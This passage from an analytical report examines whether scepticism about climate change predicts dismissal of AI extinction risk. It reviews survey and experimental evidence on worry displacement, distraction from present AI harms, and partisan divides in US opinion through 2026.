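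Research on other pairs of risks gives some reason to expect a positive correlation. *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* reports that people who reacted more emotionally to the pandemic also saw climate change as more likely, more serious and more upsetting. The researchers suggest that one crisis may have made people more sensitive to the other. This would be affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat spreads to another. However, a pre-existing fearful temperament would produce the same pattern. Participants were also living through the pandemic when they answered, whereas most people have never experienced anything like extinction from AI.

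These studies suggest that any tendency to dismiss both climate change and AI risk is probably weak. A true correlation between 0 and 0.2 would fit the evidence best, though this is a judgement from indirect results. People who dismiss climate change would then be somewhat more likely than others to dismiss AI risk, but the link would be too weak to help much in predicting an individual's view.

### Does inaction on climate change foretell inaction on AI?

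A society could neglect both risks even if few people in it dismissed either. Addressing either one requires voters to make sacrifices now for a benefit that comes later, if at all, and that other countries share even if they do nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to let the others go first. Powerful industries would also lose money from strict limits. On this argument, three decades of slow progress on greenhouse gases are a warning about AI, because the same institutions and incentives are still in place.

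There is also an economic reason for pessimism. The more likely extinction seems, the less reason people have to invest in the distant future, including in measures to prevent extinction. A growing threat might therefore weaken the motive to prevent it. Billet's results suggest the opposite, since people who expected the world to end soon gave more support to drastic measures. But people can support measures in a survey without paying for them, and the economic argument is about what people will pay for.

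However, governments that failed to control greenhouse gases did act on ozone depletion, another global and invisible threat. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and every country eventually joined. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and they were able to develop substitutes, whereas almost every business and household burns fossil fuels. AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, but it also resembles the climate case because no harmless substitute is available and rival countries hope to gain an advantage by pressing ahead. The record on climate change alone is not enough to determine which similarity will matter more.

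Politicians quickly took up the subject of existential risk from AI. *Big bang, low bar* notes that it had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. But discussing the risk does not amount to regulating it, and Chatonsky sees little sign of lasting institutions for AI.

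The societal claim implies that countries with weak climate policies should also have weak AI policies. The European Union has adopted both a binding climate target and a general law on AI, while President Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement and dismissed warnings about existential risk from AI. Both cases fit the claim, but they may reflect only a general difference in willingness to regulate, since the European Union also regulates many other things more strictly than the United States, including food and chemicals. A proper test would compare dozens of countries and control for how strictly each regulates everything else.

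## The view that concern about climate change displaces concern about AI

Some people may dismiss the risk from AI because they take climate change seriously. Someone who thinks the planet is already in an emergency has a reason to resent a rival emergency, especially a more speculative one. If such people were common enough, dismissing climate change and dismissing AI risk would be negatively correlated, whereas a shared disposition to dismiss both would make the correlation positive.

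Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make an argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that could lead someone to this position. They call climate change a civilizational and perhaps existential risk, and consider extinction by a superintelligent AI possible but extremely unlikely. They argue that making it a global priority to prevent human extinction by AI would probably distract from "more pressing matters outside of AI, such as climate change", because governments can pass only so many laws a year, money is limited, and people copy one another in what they pay attention to. They compare AI with asteroids. A large impact could wipe out humanity, but societies spend little on preventing one and concentrate on problems such as the switch to clean energy.

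A reader could accept this argument and turn against warnings about AI even if their own capacity for worry had no limit, as long as they believed that public attention is limited and that the climate deserves more of it. Concern about climate change could thus displace concern about AI through a judgement about priorities, or through emotion if people can only worry about so much at once.

### Why people rejected the CAIS statement

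The best evidence that people make this judgement about priorities comes from a 2023 Rethink Priorities study of Americans who disagreed with the CAIS statement. The organization had previously estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the new study, it recruited 1,101 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and asked them to rate their agreement and briefly explain their rating; 342 disagreed.

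One researcher sorted the objectors' explanations into themes, and a second reviewed the coding. An explanation could fall under several themes. The researchers coded only what people explicitly wrote, so "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

| Theme | Share of the 342 objectors |
|---|---:|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
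| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

Objectors often named climate change as a higher priority, although the statement mentions only pandemics and nuclear war. One called it "a closer problem", and another wrote that "AI resources should be diverted to climate change and social movements". A third expected environmental change to make humans extinct long before AI could try to.

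These people fit the displacement view well, but they were few. Objectors who cited other priorities made up about 11% of the whole sample, and Rethink Priorities does not report how many of them named climate change. Many of those it quotes mentioned only war or pandemics.

People may also be wrong about their own reasons, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who finds the idea of AI killing everyone silly might mention climate change because it makes a more respectable objection. The researchers did not measure how worried anyone was about climate change, nor did they code the comments of people who agreed with the statement. If those people were as worried about climate change as the objectors, that worry would not explain why some people objected, however often the objectors mentioned it.

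### Younger and older objectors

The researchers also compared objectors above and below the median age of 30. Younger objectors mentioned other priorities in 43.3% of their explanations, compared with 27.8% for older objectors. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0027), but the researchers found it while exploring several demographic differences and recommend checking it in a larger sample. Older objectors were more likely to say that AI would not cause extinction (28.4% compared with 19.1%), though this difference was barely significant.

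Rethink Priorities suggests that competing causes may weaken support for reducing AI risk among the young, who might otherwise be expected to support it more. However, the 43.3% is a share of only those young people who rejected the statement. If, to use invented numbers, 25% of younger people and 37% of older people rejected it, then almost the same share of each age group, about 11% and 10%, would have done so because of other priorities.

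YouGov's polls are also evidence against a strong effect of this kind, since young adults worried more than older adults about both AI and climate change. Concern about climate change might still reduce young people's concern about AI, but something else would then have to increase it by more.

### The missing mention of climate change

Some objectors may have disliked the statement's list of dangers more than its claim about AI. Someone who considers climate change the greatest threat to humanity could easily feel slighted by its absence from a list of "societal-scale risks".

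But many of the objections Rethink Priorities quotes compare AI with the dangers the statement does name. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Adding a comparison with climate change would probably not have won over people who thought this one absurd, and it might have given them another reason to disagree.

Researchers could test this by showing a random half of a sample the original statement and the other half a version that includes climate change. If people worried about the climate agreed more with the new version, the omission of climate change was probably part of the reason they agreed less with the original. If they agreed less with the new version, they probably objected to treating AI as a danger on the level of climate change. Rethink Priorities recommends similar experiments on how mentions of extinction and of other priorities affect people's responses.

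### Ranking AI lower without dismissing it

A person who says the government has more urgent things to do may still think the risk from AI is real. One objector wrote that AI "isn't inherently good" but that it was unfair to put it on the same scale as world crises. The themes closest to dismissing the risk are that AI will not cause extinction, that humans will control it, that it is incapable of harm, that it has no physical form, and that the fear comes from science fiction. Together, these themes cover at most 41% of objectors, or about 13% of the whole sample, since some explanations may fall under more than one theme. Some of those people still wanted companies or governments to monitor AI carefully.

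Other objectors dismissed the risk by ranking it below other problems. Someone who says "It is nothing compared to wars or pandemics" comes close to saying that AI deserves no attention. Survey researchers would have to ask these people whether they would support work on AI risk if it took nothing away from their preferred cause.

Rethink Priorities says that objectors often combined "other priorities" with "not yet", since 7.9% of them mentioned both, the most of any pair of themes. But 36% of objectors mentioned one theme and 21.6% the other, so about 7.8% would have mentioned both if the themes were unrelated. Objectors who thought the danger was distant were about as likely as the rest to say that other problems mattered more.

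People can also take extinction seriously without putting it first. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but that it should be society's highest priority only if the chance of extinction were at least about 30%. Someone with these views might reject the CAIS statement if they took "global priority" to mean that AI should come before everything else.

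### Finite worry and spreading worry

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so as they grow more worried about one threat they become less worried about others. If the hypothesis is right, a summer of severe wildfires that makes people more worried about climate change should also make them less worried about AI.

If fear of one risk spreads to others, as the theory of affect generalisation predicts, the wildfires would make them more afraid of AI. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that reading about one person's death raised people's estimates of how often others died, even from unrelated causes.

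Researchers cannot easily tell from a single survey which hypothesis is right. Suppose Anna rates her worry about climate change at 8 out of 10 and her worry about AI at 6, while Ben gives 3 and 2. After a heatwave, Anna gives 9 and 5 and Ben gives 4 and 1. Both became less worried about AI as they became more worried about the climate, as the finite pool hypothesis predicts. But Anna is still more worried than Ben about both threats, so a survey of people like them would find a positive correlation between the two worries. Differences in how anxious people are in general can therefore hide displacement, so researchers need to follow the same people over time.

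### Climate concern during the pandemic

The finite pool hypothesis gained support after the 2008 financial crisis, when concern about climate change fell in several countries. In Britain, some of this fall reflected growing doubt that climate change was real or serious. Displacement might therefore lead people to dismiss a threat as well as worry less about it, if they find it easier to doubt the threat than to admit that they have stopped thinking about it.

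COVID-19 was a better test because it frightened almost everyone at once. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China as the pandemic developed. As people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier poster on the project, describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too.

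Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change showed no significant change. The fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% of the sample thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the reverse.

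Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, too few to halve the climate share by diluting it. People must have been writing less about the climate, perhaps partly because the lockdown had stopped climate protests.

Different beliefs about a threat may also have different effects on concern about other threats. Among 434 American adults surveyed in February 2021, those who thought COVID-19 was more severe were more concerned about climate change, but those who thought they were more likely to catch it were less concerned. One interpretation is that seeing one danger as grave makes other dangers seem grave too, while feeling personally threatened reduces concern about them. If so, worry about losing a job to AI might reduce concern about climate change even if fear of human extinction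 did not. However, the survey took place only once, so it does not show that either belief changed anyone's concern.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a research review, finds mixed evidence overall for a "finite pool of worry", the idea that concern about one threat reduces concern about others. It cites some evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

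These studies all test whether a new threat reduces people's established worry about the climate. The displacement view of AI is instead that worry about the climate leaves little room for worry about a new threat. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If that pool is finite, climate change would leave less room in it for AI, and the studies cannot rule this out. But people who were already concerned about climate change still became worried about COVID-19, which was also a new threat.

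Findings about COVID-19 may not fully apply to AI, though. *Credible Threat* reports that people see the pandemic and climate change as similar risks in many ways, which may help worry about one spread to the other. Sisco and colleagues found that this similarity did not fully explain why the two worries rose together. AI may seem less similar to either, and it has not put large numbers of people in hospital as the pandemic did.

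### Competing worries in Europe

In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023) argue that worries can both compete and spread. They used surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019, in which people named up to two of the most important issues facing them personally. They analysed the results with a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to model competition and predation between species.

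Marasco and colleagues found that growing concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment 60.6% of the time, while growing concern about the environment raised concern about the economy 61.7% of the time. They propose a "pyramid of worries", with the economy and personal safety at the bottom and the environment at the top, where other worries easily displace it. They did not include AI among the issues, but fear that AI will cause human extinction would presumably also sit near the top, since it is even further from people's daily lives. If so, worries about rent and crime would be more likely than worries about climate change to displace concern about AI.

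This evidence is much weaker than the pandemic studies. Respondents could name only two issues, so an issue could drop off someone's list even if they were as worried about it as before. The researchers also had only national totals, so they could not tell whether the people who became more worried about the economy were the same people who became less worried about the environment. And the model gives the same 60.6% for the effect of other worries in general on worry about the environment, so the figure does not show that economic worry displaces environmental worry more than other worries do.

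### The charge that extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the CAIS statement made the related charge that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The day after the statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that extreme future risks should be part of the conversation but "should not dominate it", and that society would hardly be ready for future dangers if it neglected current ones. A few weeks later, the *Nature* editorial that *Big bang, low bar* criticizes made the charge more sharply.

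*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. One version holds that this talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from those harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms.

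Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives change what individuals think. They ran three experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how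 capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
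| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made existential harm from AI seem more plausible, and if anything they did the same for immediate harm. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger Study 3. The effect and p-value reported in Study 3 imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely to be a general effect.

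The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presented the result as showing that people worry more about present risks. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, points out that people may consider extinction less likely without being less concerned about it.

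### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction displaces concern about other harms from AI. For climate change, the more relevant question is whether an existing concern displaces fear of extinction from AI. A commenter on the same commentary similarly noted that the result may not hold in reverse. The group that read about immediate harms could help answer this, but this would still be comparing two fears about AI. Learning that AI is biased could make its other dangers more believable, while learning about melting glaciers would not.

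The researchers also asked people to rate the importance of other societal issues, but they reported only the ratings of AI in the article. Their data are public, so if climate change was among those issues, anyone could check whether the extinction headlines made it seem less important.

Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news about climate change. Participants could give every harm a high rating, so the experiments could not show what they would give up if forced to choose. For example, an activist with one free evening a week might be equally alarmed by AI and climate change but have time to campaign on only one.

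Critics who make the distraction charge often worry more about institutions than about individual opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms, including environmental ones. Legislators could neglect these harms even if voters remained just as worried about them.

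The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said that he was wrong about both individuals and institutions. In remarks quoted in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, he says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners against extinction and campaigners against present harms have often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

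The evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether the extinction debate took money and attention away from AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, after extinction had become a major news story, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows how much money or time present harms would have received without the extinction debate.

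AI safety is unlikely to have taken much money from climate policy, which has a far larger budget. A long public panic about AI could more easily draw attention away from the climate, as the pandemic did. Campaigners who fear this have a reason to play down AI risk, whatever they privately think of the danger.

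## The view that political identity decides which risks people accept

Party affiliation is one of the best predictors of what Americans think about climate change. A political account explains this pattern, while a general habit of dismissing warnings or a limited capacity for worry does not. On this account, people accept or reject a risk partly because their answer shows which side they are on, so someone who dismisses climate change will also dismiss AI risk only if their side dismisses both.

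### Cultural cognition

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people face far more dangers than they can pay attention to, and tend to fear the ones they can blame on institutions they already dislike. For example, an egalitarian who resents big business readily believes that industry is poisoning the air, a claim that someone who prizes free enterprise is quick to doubt.

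Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed this idea into a theory called cultural cognition, which he and his colleagues tested with surveys and experiments. They place people on two scales. The first, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, measures how far people think rank and tradition should determine who gets what. The second, from individualism to communitarianism, measures whether they think people should look after themselves or one another. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt that climate change is dangerous because the obvious remedies restrict business. Egalitarian communitarians tend to accept the danger because they would welcome those remedies anyway.

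In this theory, even intelligent people have reason to adopt their group's view of a risk. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with their group can lose them friends, so they have more reason to agree with the group than to be right. Intelligent people may be better at defending the group's view. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that disagreement between cultural groups about climate risk was greatest among the people who best understood science and numbers.

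In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested the claim about remedies more directly. They gave people the same warming forecast but paired it with different policies. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when the remedy relied on the free market, but 22% did when it relied on government regulation. Democrats' answers hardly differed. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that people don't judge a risk only on the evidence for it.

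Other psychologists, including Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, object that many experiments of this kind cannot distinguish group loyalty from ordinary reasoning. A conservative who has always heard from trusted sources that climate scientists exaggerate has some reason to doubt the next study, even without wanting to please anyone. Either process could produce political sorting, in which supporters of different parties come to disagree on an issue.

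Cultural cognition theory does not clearly predict which side will fear AI. It gives individualists a reason to dismiss the risk, since they dislike the usual remedies of government oversight and limits on companies. But people who value tradition also have reasons to fear a technology that could displace workers and blur the line between humans and machines. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which few Americans then knew much about, Kahan and colleagues found that people who read a short, balanced account divided along cultural lines, while those who received no information did not. AI might likewise have begun without a political meaning and acquired one later. Because the theory could accommodate a split in either direction, the dates and sizes of the party gaps are more informative than its predictions.

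### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change did not always divide Americans by party. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty. In the late 1990s, about half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

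The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, which made the costs of acting on climate change concrete. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks campaigned against the limits and the science behind them, while Al Gore, a Democrat, became the best-known advocate for action. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans said that the effects of global warming had begun. The Republican presidential candidate that year, John McCain, still supported a cap on emissions. But in 2009 only eight Republicans in the House voted for a bill to create one, and supporting such measures soon hurt candidates in Republican primaries.

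The partisan division over climate change therefore took more than a decade to develop, and it grew as Congress considered specific remedies with identifiable winners and losers. Widespread polling about extinction from AI began only in 2023.

### Party and the two risks in August 2025

If party affiliation explained why the same people dismissed both risks, Republicans should have been less likely than Democrats to pick either climate change or AI as a likely cause of human extinction. YouGov published results by party for its August 2025 survey, which let people pick up to three causes. The shares of the sample below are approximate and based on the party balance YouGov used for weighting.

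| Group | Share of sample | Picked climate change | Picked AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Democrats | 31% | 56% | 12% |
| Independents | 37% | 33% | 18% |
| Republicans | 32% | 12% | 18% |

Democrats were more than four times as likely as Republicans to pick climate change, but less likely to pick AI. From these figures we can work out how strongly party alone would connect the two answers. Assume that within each group, picking climate change has no relation to picking AI. The share of the whole sample picking both would then be:

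0.31 × 0.56 × 0.12 + 0.37 × 0.33 × 0.18 + 0.32 × 0.12 × 0.18 = 0.0497

Across the sample, 33.4% picked climate change and 16.1% picked AI. If the answers were unrelated overall, 0.334 × 0.161, or 0.0539, would have picked both. The correlation due to party is the difference between these shares, divided by the product of the standard deviations of the two answers:

(0.0497 − 0.0539) / √(0.334 × 0.666 × 0.161 × 0.839) ≈ −0.02

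Party differences would lead about 15% of the people who picked climate change to pick AI too, compared with 17% of the people who didn't pick climate change. So in 2025 party could not have made people who dismissed climate change more likely to dismiss AI. If anything, it made them very slightly less likely to.

The six-point Republican lead on AI may not be real. With 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans in the sample, its margin of error is about seven points after allowing for weighting. Republicans also had more picks left for other causes because so few of them picked climate change. They averaged about 1.9 picks for other causes, compared with 1.6 for Democrats. It is safest to conclude that the parties were deeply divided over climate change but barely over AI.

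### The gap that opened in 2026

YouGov has since found a clear ideological difference in fear of extinction from AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If each group had about 300 people, as is typical of a YouGov poll, a 17-point difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

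The gap on this question opened because liberals became more worried that AI could end humanity, while conservatives' views stayed about the same. On climate change, by contrast, Republicans grew more doubtful as Democrats grew more convinced.

The parties' attitudes to AI in daily life, by contrast, converged. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but their share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. These opposite shifts left the national share almost unchanged. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives it as 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

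Other surveys help to date the change. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and concluded in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that AI was still "a relatively nonpartisan issue". In early 2026, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to fear that a technology would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults whether they expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years, and reported a small difference between the parties in *Artificial Intelligence*. Two polls in late September, after the AI industry's own warnings about extinction, found much larger gaps. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, and Labow (2026), in *Most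 adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported the views of 2,140 adults on the pace of development.

| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
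| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% | −6 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI will be mostly or very risky for society | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI will have a negative impact on the United States | 41% | 36% | +5 |
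| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every 2026 survey, but the surveys' questions differ too much to show that the September warnings quadrupled the gap. A respondent who says AI is developing "too fast" is partly giving an opinion on policy, on which the parties were already far apart. In Annenberg's survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a 22-point gap, while the gap in expectations of harm was only five points. The gap on regulation had been 24 points in February and March. YouGov's 24-point gap concerns only the strongest answer, "very serious", so many of the remaining Republicans may still have thought the risks somewhat serious.

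If we repeat the earlier calculation with the same climate figures but YouGov's September figures for AI, including the 45% of independents who called its risks very serious, party would now contribute a correlation of about +0.07 between attitudes toward AI and climate change. The calculation combines two surveys and uses a question that doesn't mention extinction, so the sign is more informative than the exact value. Party has begun to connect the two attitudes in the direction that the claim about dismissal requires, but only weakly.

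The connection could become stronger, though the same method suggests a limit. If members of each party had picked AI from the 2025 list as often as they picked climate change, party would have contributed a correlation of only 0.14. A question that divided the parties more sharply would raise this figure, as would differences between moderate and committed supporters of the same party. But the correlation across individuals can be modest even when the gaps between parties are large, because many people disagree with their own party.

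### Why Democrats became more worried

People may worry more about a technology when they distrust the government that regulates it. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. By comparison, 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats' greater trust in a foreign regulator suggests that they were judging who held power as well as the technology.

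The timing partly supports this explanation. Republicans worried more about AI in daily life under President Biden and less once Trump was in office. But Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when their party held the presidency, and conservatives' fear of extinction did not fall under Trump. If control of the White House is the main cause, the difference in concern between the parties should reverse when the other party next wins the presidency.

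A related explanation is that people take cues from political leaders and other prominent figures. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. In a Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. A voter can accept that AI might destroy humanity and still think letting China build it first would be worse, so Trump's position might affect support for a slowdown more than belief in the danger.

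Republicans were not simply following Trump on AI, since many of his supporters evidently did not know his position well enough to copy it. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken in mid-September, 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure, while 77% approved of his performance as president. Asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation and 28% said safety.

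Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to persuade people to worry about catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The conservatives' response is surprising in Musk's case because he supported Trump in 2024, and it suggests that people don't simply believe whoever is politically closest to them.

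The same research raises a problem for the theory that people reject risks because they dislike the remedies. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, respondents supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including a compulsory "kill switch" and stricter export controls on AI chips. If conservatives shared that support, dislike of the remedies cannot explain why the warnings failed to persuade them. They may have distrusted the messengers instead.

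Distrust of technology companies could also make people more afraid of what those companies build. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust this common must exist in both parties, so it can explain a difference between them only if it is much stronger in one party or leads the two parties to different conclusions. Some people who distrust AI executives will fear their products, while others will dismiss the executives' warnings as advertising.

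Differences in experience with AI don't explain much either. Regular users are generally less worried, but the parties barely differ in how much they use AI. In the Annenberg survey, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used it many times or almost every day in the previous month. The difference is larger at the two ends of the political range. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI but only 18% used it regularly, compared with 61% and 28% of the very conservative.

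### Data centres and the climate

Concern about climate change may have made Democrats warier of AI. The data centres that train and run AI use large amounts of electricity, often from fossil fuels, and many need water for cooling. In a September 2025 AP-NORC poll, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Respondents were nearly twice as likely to expect AI to hurt the environment as to help it.

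The parties differ more over AI's effect on the environment than over any of its other effects in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, which covered 13 areas in 2026. The table shows the share who expect a negative impact over the next ten years in seven of those areas.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 |
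| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Household utility costs | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 |

One would expect this if people applied an existing view about the environment to a new technology. The parties differ least on medical research, where they have no comparable dispute about AI. Similarly, conservatives in Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey were not significantly less worried about AI overall, but they were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed.

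People who worry about AI's electricity use could then come to fear extinction from AI too, since people who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about others. If, to use invented numbers, concern about AI's energy use had a correlation of 0.4 with concern about climate change and 0.5 with fear of extinction from AI, this route alone would create a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, between climate concern and fear of extinction. That would be more than party contributes. It would not require a general habit of worrying or loyalty to a party, since someone who dismissed climate change would just have one less reason to dislike AI.

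However, concern about AI's environmental effects was already widespread in September 2025, and Eom and colleagues found almost no party difference in the perceived risk of AI a month later. The environmental link therefore cannot have been enough to divide the parties then. It may have strengthened as data centres became a local political issue.

Some people oppose data centres for reasons other than the climate. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in early spring 2026 to 61% that summer. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so it grew at least as fast in the party less concerned about climate change. A climate sceptic could still object to higher electricity bills, noise or the loss of farmland. Local opposition might therefore bring the parties closer together on AI, even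 though they differ in their concern about emissions.

### Where the parties agree

Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they worry about AI, but neither group favors unrestricted AI. Labow reports that similar shares of each want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differ more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. In the Annenberg survey, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had regulated AI too much.

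This is very different from climate change, where many Republicans reject both the seriousness of the problem and the main remedies. A Republican who favours strict controls on AI has little motive to deny the danger to avoid them. But agreement on general aims may weaken once a specific bill is proposed. Republican support for action on climate change weakened as proposals began to impose identifiable costs, and most Americans have not yet had to consider what they would give up for safer AI.

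Voters also don't associate the issue strongly with either party. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Labow found the parties almost level later that month, at 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Each side's position on AI is still much less definite than its position on climate change.

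### Outside the United States

Climate change is unusually partisan in the United States. In 2018 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues reported that conservative ideology was more strongly and consistently related to climate scepticism there than in the 24 other countries they studied, and that the relationship was weak in most of the others. Britain's Climate Change Act passed its final vote in the House of Commons by 463 to 3 in 2008. A year later, an American emissions bill divided Congress almost entirely by party.

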